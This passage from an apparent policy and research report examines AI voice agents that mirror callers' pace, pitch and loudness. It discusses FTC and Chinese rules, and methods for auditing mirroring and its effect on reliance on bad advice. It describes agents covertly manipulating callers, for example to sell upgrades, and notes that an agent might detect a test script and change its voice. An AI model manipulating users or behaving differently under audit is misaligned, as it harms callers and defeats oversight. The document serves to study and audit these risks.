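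To be unfair, a practice must cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. People can't easily avoid an influence they don't know about, so hidden mirroring could meet that part of the test. Substantial injury is harder to establish. If mirroring led 1% of a million callers to buy a $30 seat upgrade they would otherwise have refused, they would have spent $300,000. The Commission can add up small losses, but the callers also received better seats.

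In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots. The orders were part of an inquiry and did not create new rules.

Two other laws deal with voices but would seldom affect mirroring. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices fall under the law on automated phone calls, so companies generally need consent before calling people with them. That consent covers the call, not how the agent speaks. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a "voiceprint". A speaker's average pitch and pace probably wouldn't qualify, since many people share them, but the voiceprints that speaker verification software uses are a much clearer case.

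### China

China's rules on humanlike AI cover emotional influence most extensively. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they took effect on 15 July 2026 and apply to services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction by text, audio or video.

Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI. The measures also forbid providers to cater to users excessively, make them emotionally dependent, damage their real relationships, or manipulate them emotionally into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Providers may not design a service to control users psychologically or make them addicted.

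None of these bans mentions vocal mirroring, and "catering" more naturally suggests flattery or constant agreement. But the rule on design could apply if a provider used a voice to make people dependent. Regulators would still need evidence that the voice contributed to the dependence, and the trials of daily use haven't isolated that effect. A provider that added mirroring to an existing companion might also have to submit a new safety assessment, because the measures require one when new technology significantly changes a service.

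The measures avoid this problem of proof for children by banning virtual partners and virtual family members. Other humanlike services need a guardian's consent for users under 14. A virtual girlfriend for a 15-year-old is therefore illegal even if its voice never adapts, while a permitted companion could mirror the user's voice as long as it followed the rules on dependence and manipulation.

The measures exclude customer service, work assistants and education, unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. They therefore wouldn't cover the airline's agent, even if it mirrored callers to sell them upgrades. The fines are also small, at no more than 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation endangers users' lives or health and causes harm. The authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service, which is a greater threat to large companies than the fines.

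## How vocal mirroring could be audited

An outsider can test whether a voice agent mirrors by calling it many times, saying the same words at different speeds, pitches and volumes, and measuring how the agent's voice changes. Testing whether the mirroring distorts trust takes a larger experiment, because participants have to receive both good and bad advice and have something to lose by following it. Nobody appears to have published either test for a commercial agent, but researchers have developed most of the methods.

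### Scripted callers

To test the airline's agent, an auditor could write a short script in which a caller gives a booking number and asks for help checking in. A speech synthesizer reads the caller's lines, so the words are the same in every call. The caller speaks at an ordinary pace for the first few turns, because an agent that follows changes in a voice needs a baseline. Then the caller speeds up or slows down, and the auditor compares the agent's pace before and after. The auditor varies pitch and loudness in separate calls to find out which features the agent follows.

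The table gives invented results for three agents. Each figure is the average change from the agent's own earlier pace.

| Change in the caller's pace | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20% | −17% | +1% | +9% |
| −10% | −10% | −2% | +4% |
| 0% | +1% | 0% | 0% |
| +10% | +8% | +1% | −5% |
| +20% | +18% | 0% | −8% |

A regression finds the straight line that best predicts the agent's change (y) from the caller's change (x). Because the changes in each column average zero, the slope of that line is simply

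slope = sum of (x × y) ÷ sum of x²

For agent A, the products add up to 880 and the squares to 1,000, so the slope is 0.88. The agent changes its pace by 0.88% for every 1% change in the caller's, which is clear mirroring. Agent B has a slope of 0.01 and doesn't adapt. Agent C has a slope of −0.43, so it slows down for fast callers, as a complementary agent might to calm them. Calming would be the more likely explanation if it slowed down only for fast callers who also sounded upset.

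A measured slope near zero does not rule out weak mirroring. A model that learned to follow a speaker's pace only as loosely as the people in Levitan and Hirschberg's recordings followed each other's would have a slope of about 0.15. If the agent's pace also varied by 10% from reply to reply for other reasons, an auditor would need about 175 replies for a good chance of detecting that slope. That is a lot of calls to make by hand, but a computer could make them easily.

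Limits on how much the agent's voice can change also lower the slope. Suppose an agent copies changes in loudness exactly, up to the 5% cap that Gálvez and colleagues used. If the caller's loudness rises and falls by 5% and by 10%, the slope will be 0.6, even though the agent mirrors perfectly within its range. Auditors should therefore plot the results as well as report the slope.

### Keeping the calls comparable

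An agent's wording will vary between calls, and some sentences are naturally spoken faster than others. To reduce this problem, the caller can ask the agent to read back the booking number, and the auditor can measure only that reply. The caller also needs a consistent way to answer unexpected questions. *Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) solved this with simulated users who follow a fixed rule. They reveal a particular need, such as avoiding overnight flights, if the assistant asks about it. When asked a general question, they reveal only the most important need that the current offer doesn't meet.

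Synthetic callers are useful only if their delivery comes across as intended. Liu and colleagues had their users say things like "That could work..." in a hesitant or satisfied voice, then asked people to judge from the recordings whether the user's needs had been met. The listeners were right 92% of the time. An auditor who wants a caller to sound hurried, not just fast, should run a similar check.

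Agents might also respond differently to synthetic and human speech. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a study of models that agree too readily with users, compared the two by having three people record 100 maths questions. On one measure of excessive agreement, Qwen2-Audio scored 70.2 with synthetic speech and an average of 70.0 with the human speakers. The similar scores are reassuring about what the model says, but the study didn't test whether its tone of voice was also the same.

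Some agents may adapt slowly, so a caller who changes pace for only one turn could miss the effect. *Studying Mutual Phonetic Influence with a Web-Based Spoken Dialogue System* (Raveh, Steiner and colleagues, 2018) describes a German system that collects examples of how the user pronounces a sound before changing its own pronunciation. Researchers can set how quickly and how far it converges. They can also repeat a run by playing it a participant's old recordings in the original order. An auditor could first run the scripted calls on a similar system, adapted to follow pace, to check that the test recovers the chosen speed and degree of convergence.

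### What published audio tests measure

*ProsodyLM* reports the published test closest to this one. Two characters, Tom and Mary, each spoke a line in voices that differed strongly in pitch, pace or energy, and the model then voiced their next lines. The differences in pitch and pace carried over to the new lines, but the difference in energy didn't. The other models compared carried over almost none of the differences. This result shows that the model kept each character's manner of speaking, whereas mirroring would make Mary sound more like Tom. To test for mirroring, researchers could change only Tom's line and measure Mary's reply.

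*Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* shows that researchers can measure changes in a commercial agent's delivery. After an interruption, GPT-4o sped up and raised its pitch, and Gemini did so less. Two other systems, Freeze-Omni and Sonic, became quieter with little change in pace or pitch. If the benchmark played the same interruption both quickly and slowly, it would also test for mirroring.

Other audio tests use matched callers but examine only what the agent says or does. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) changes one property of a voice while keeping the words and recording conditions the same. In one item, a child's voice replaces an adult's, and the model should tell the child to get an adult's help. OpenAI also used synthetic callers to evaluate GPT-4o, but scored only the text of the answers unless a test concerned the sound.

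An agent may also detect a caller's tone without acting on it, so evidence that it can detect how fast a caller speaks isn't evidence that it mirrors the caller. In a separate test of perception, the main speech model that Liu and colleagues studied correctly judged whether a user's needs had been met 85% of the time. But adding audio to the transcript raised the two speech models' average success at finding the best option only from 14.3% to 15.1%. Success rose to 39.6% when the models first wrote down what they had inferred from the user's voice.

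### Shuffled conversations

A regulator working from recordings of real calls can't control how the callers spoke. Two voices may sound similar because they were similar to begin with, so the regulator needs to know how similar they would be if neither speaker adapted to the other from turn to turn. Willi, Borrie and colleagues (2018) estimated this in *A Discriminative Acoustic-Prosodic Approach for Measuring Local Entrainment* by comparing real conversations with "sham" ones made from the same recordings.

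The researchers used 53 conversations in which pairs of students looked for differences between two pictures. They divided each speaker's turns into thirds and paired each third with a different third of the partner's turns. This produced two sham conversations for each real one, with the same two voices but without the original exchanges. At each change of speaker, software calculated how the two adjacent turns differed on hundreds of acoustic measures. It then found the weighted combinations of these differences that best separated real conversations from shams.

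Willi and colleagues used the resulting scores to predict which pairs had found more differences between the pictures, with up to 72% accuracy, compared with 54% for always guessing the larger group. The 72% came from the best of three prediction methods. With another method, the new scores did worse than older measures of entrainment (56% against 64%). They don't report how accurately the scores distinguish real conversations from sham ones. The sham conversations are more useful to an auditor than this prediction.

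Suppose a caller averages 5, 6 and 4 syllables per second in the three parts of a call, and a mirroring agent averages 5.2, 5.8 and 4.6. The average gap is 0.33 in the real conversation, compared with 1.13 and 1.0 in the two shams. A static agent that always spoke at 5 would have an average gap of 0.67 in the real conversation and both shams, so shuffling would make no difference.

This method can miss synchrony when one voice is always higher or faster than the other, because the average gap can be the same however the turns are paired. An auditor can avoid this by first subtracting each speaker's average, then comparing how the voices change.

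Mehlman and colleagues used a related comparison without shuffling. For each pair of speakers, they tested whether utterances from the same turn were more alike than utterances from different turns, using the model

difference = usual difference for this pair + γ × (1 if same turn, 0 if not) + error

A negative γ means the speakers were more alike in the same turn than in different turns. For average pitch among adults, γ was −25.8, so two people's pitches were about 26 Hz closer in the same turn. The test found no such effect with the animated alien, but it could have missed one. The researchers didn't adjust the measurements for each speaker's average, so the test couldn't have detected a participant following the alien's pitch if that pitch was always above or below the participant's own.

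With both methods, an auditor can also mistake a shared reaction for adaptation. A caller and an agent may both slow down when they exchange a booking number, without either following the other. Scripted calls are better evidence because the auditor decides when the caller's pace changes. Shuffling and same-turn comparisons are most useful for checking whether an effect found in scripted calls also occurs with real customers. Researchers can already study the wording of real chats this way. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) uses existing logs of people's conversations with language models. Voice recordings are harder to share.

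### Testing reliance on bad advice

An agent could mirror strongly without affecting anyone's decisions, so the scripted calls can't show whether mirroring does harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. The paper reports nine Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people, which measured how often a model used manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear, and separately how far people's beliefs and decisions changed. Telling the model to use these techniques increased their use, but in many cases it didn't change people's decisions any further. The experiments used only text, and the paper leaves audio to future work.

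Existing experiments on persuasion by voice don't isolate mirroring either. In 2024, OpenAI tested how GPT-4o's voice affected the political opinions of more than 3,800 Americans. Its recorded clips had 78% of the effect of clips by people, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations with people. Because the test compared an AI with people, it can't show which features of the AI's voice mattered. For GPT-Live, OpenAI had testers look for scams and manipulation, but the system card gives no figures for either.

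In a better trial, participants would phone a travel agent and make a series of choices, such as which ticket to buy, earning a small bonus for each good one. Half would talk to a mirroring agent and half to a static one that used the same words. Both agents would sometimes recommend the better option and sometimes the worse one. Unlike the players in the card game, participants could reject the advice. The researchers wouldn't reveal which advice was bad until they explained the experiment at the end, because participants who knew earlier might stop trusting the agent, whichever voice it used.

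*The Sound of Persuasion* shows that researchers can run a randomized trial by phone. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls*, reports that the researchers sorted people by gender and party before randomly assigning them, which kept the groups balanced. A mirroring trial could sort people by gender and usual speaking pace.

The trial should record what people choose, because they may not know what influenced them. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports an experiment in which 86% of participants followed advice from Anthropic's model Claude, but only a small fraction acknowledged its role in their decision.

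The invented results below show how an auditor would calculate the effect.

| Share of advice that people followed | Good advice | Bad advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static voice | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Mirroring voice | 76% | 50% | 26 points |
| Effect of mirroring | +6 points | +10 points | −4 points |

Mirroring raises reliance on bad advice by 10 percentage points, from 40% to 50%. It also makes people slightly worse at telling good advice from bad, since the gap between their reliance on each falls from 30 points to 26.

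Whether this harms people overall depends on how often the agent is right. If 80% of its advice is good, people make the right choice 68% of the time with the static voice (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 60%) and about 71% of the time with the mirroring voice. If only half of its advice is good, mirroring lowers the share of right choices from 65% to 63%. The two voices do equally well when 62.5% of the advice is good, if following bad advice does as much harm as rejecting good advice.

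The hypothetical airline agent in the first section was right about departure times 95% of the time and refund rules 60% of the time. Given the figures in the table, mirroring would improve callers' decisions about departures by about 5 points and slightly worsen their decisions about refunds. An auditor therefore needs to measure the agent's accuracy on each subject as well as the effect of its voice.

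### How many people the trial needs

No published experiment has measured how much mirroring raises reliance on bad advice, so any sample size is a rough estimate. The table assumes each person hears one piece of bad advice and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. The first three rows also assume 40% of people follow bad advice from the static voice.

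| Basis for the estimate | Rise in reliance on bad advice | People needed for each voice |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of loudness mirroring in Buenos Aires | 3.5 points | 3,100 |
| Clearest preferences in Buenos Aires | 7 points | 780 |
| Invented example above | 10 points | 390 |
| Authoritative Mandarin voice | 55 points | 10 |

The last row uses Zhang and colleagues' result for false information, which is a poor guide to mirroring because their voices had a fixed style. The 7-point estimate is more useful, although Gálvez and colleagues measured which of two helpers people chose, not whether they accepted advice. Of their two clearest results, one favoured mirroring and the other went against it, so the trial should test for a fall in reliance as well as a rise.

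To detect a 7-point effect, researchers would need about 1,560 people to hear the bad advice, and as many again for the good advice if different people heard it. They would need fewer people if each person made many choices. For example, if each participant heard ten pieces of good advice and ten of bad, and each person's responses to the bad advice had a correlation of 0.1, about 150 people for each voice would be enough.

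Showing that mirroring makes people worse at telling good advice from bad requires a much larger trial. Detecting the 4-point fall in the invented example would take about 17,000 people if each heard one piece of advice. A smaller trial might show that people follow more bad advice, but not whether they have become worse at judging advice or just more willing to follow any advice.

The results of even a large trial may not apply to other subjects or countries. Akbulut and colleagues found that their model influenced people most in conversations about finance and least in those about health, and results also differed between Britain, the United States and India. An audit of an airline's agent in one country would therefore be weak evidence about a bank's agent in another.

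### Obstacles to an audit

Companies may replace a voice model before an auditor finishes testing it. OpenAI announced GPT-Realtime-2 in May 2026, and two versions of GPT-Live followed by the end of November. Auditors could rerun the scripted calls automatically for every version, but repeating a trial with hundreds of people would be much slower. Reports should at least name the exact version tested. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, for example, gives dated names for the transcription and speech models in its audio experiment.

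Two users may also hear different versions of the same agent. Pal (2026) reports in *Gemini could finally let you choose how friendly it sounds* that Google was testing settings for energy, warmth, formality and speaking speed. An auditor could test the default settings and a few common alternatives, but not every combination. If an agent remembered how its regular customers spoke, the auditor would need accounts with a history of calls, because a new test caller wouldn't reveal how the agent treated those customers.

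Outsiders can usually measure only the sound that reaches them. A phone line may level out loudness in both directions, so an agent that does adjust to a caller's volume could appear not to. A company might also forbid automated calls, or recognise a familiar script and answer it in a voice that doesn't adapt to the caller. Auditors can vary the scripts, but a regulator with the power to demand access to the system would get more reliable results.

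The reliance trial also needs a static version of the agent, and a speech-to-speech model may have no switch that turns mirroring off. An auditor could instead have software transcribe each participant's speech and read it to the agent in a steady synthetic voice, so that the agent has no vocal changes to follow. Losing those cues might also change the agent's words, and the extra step would delay its replies. To keep the comparison fair, the auditor could use the same process for both groups but have the synthetic voice reproduce the participant's changes in pace, pitch and loudness for one of them.

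This arrangement would show what happens when the agent can respond to those changes, but it might not isolate the effect of mirroring. If the agent also gave kinder answers to people who sounded hurried, they might trust it because of the kindness. Auditors could check the transcripts for such differences. A separate synthesizer that mirrors by a known rule would allow a cleaner test, but the results might not apply to the commercial agent.

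Recordings of real callers raise privacy problems because a voice can identify a person. Because of this risk, OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to name private speakers, which raised correct refusals from 83% to 98% in its tests. Scripted callers avoid the problem because they can use synthetic voices. For real calls, a company could give auditors only the average pace, pitch and loudness of each turn. These averages would be enough for the shuffled comparison, but auditors couldn't check them against the recordings. A regulator might therefore want to inspect a small sample of recordings on the company's premises, with the callers' consent.
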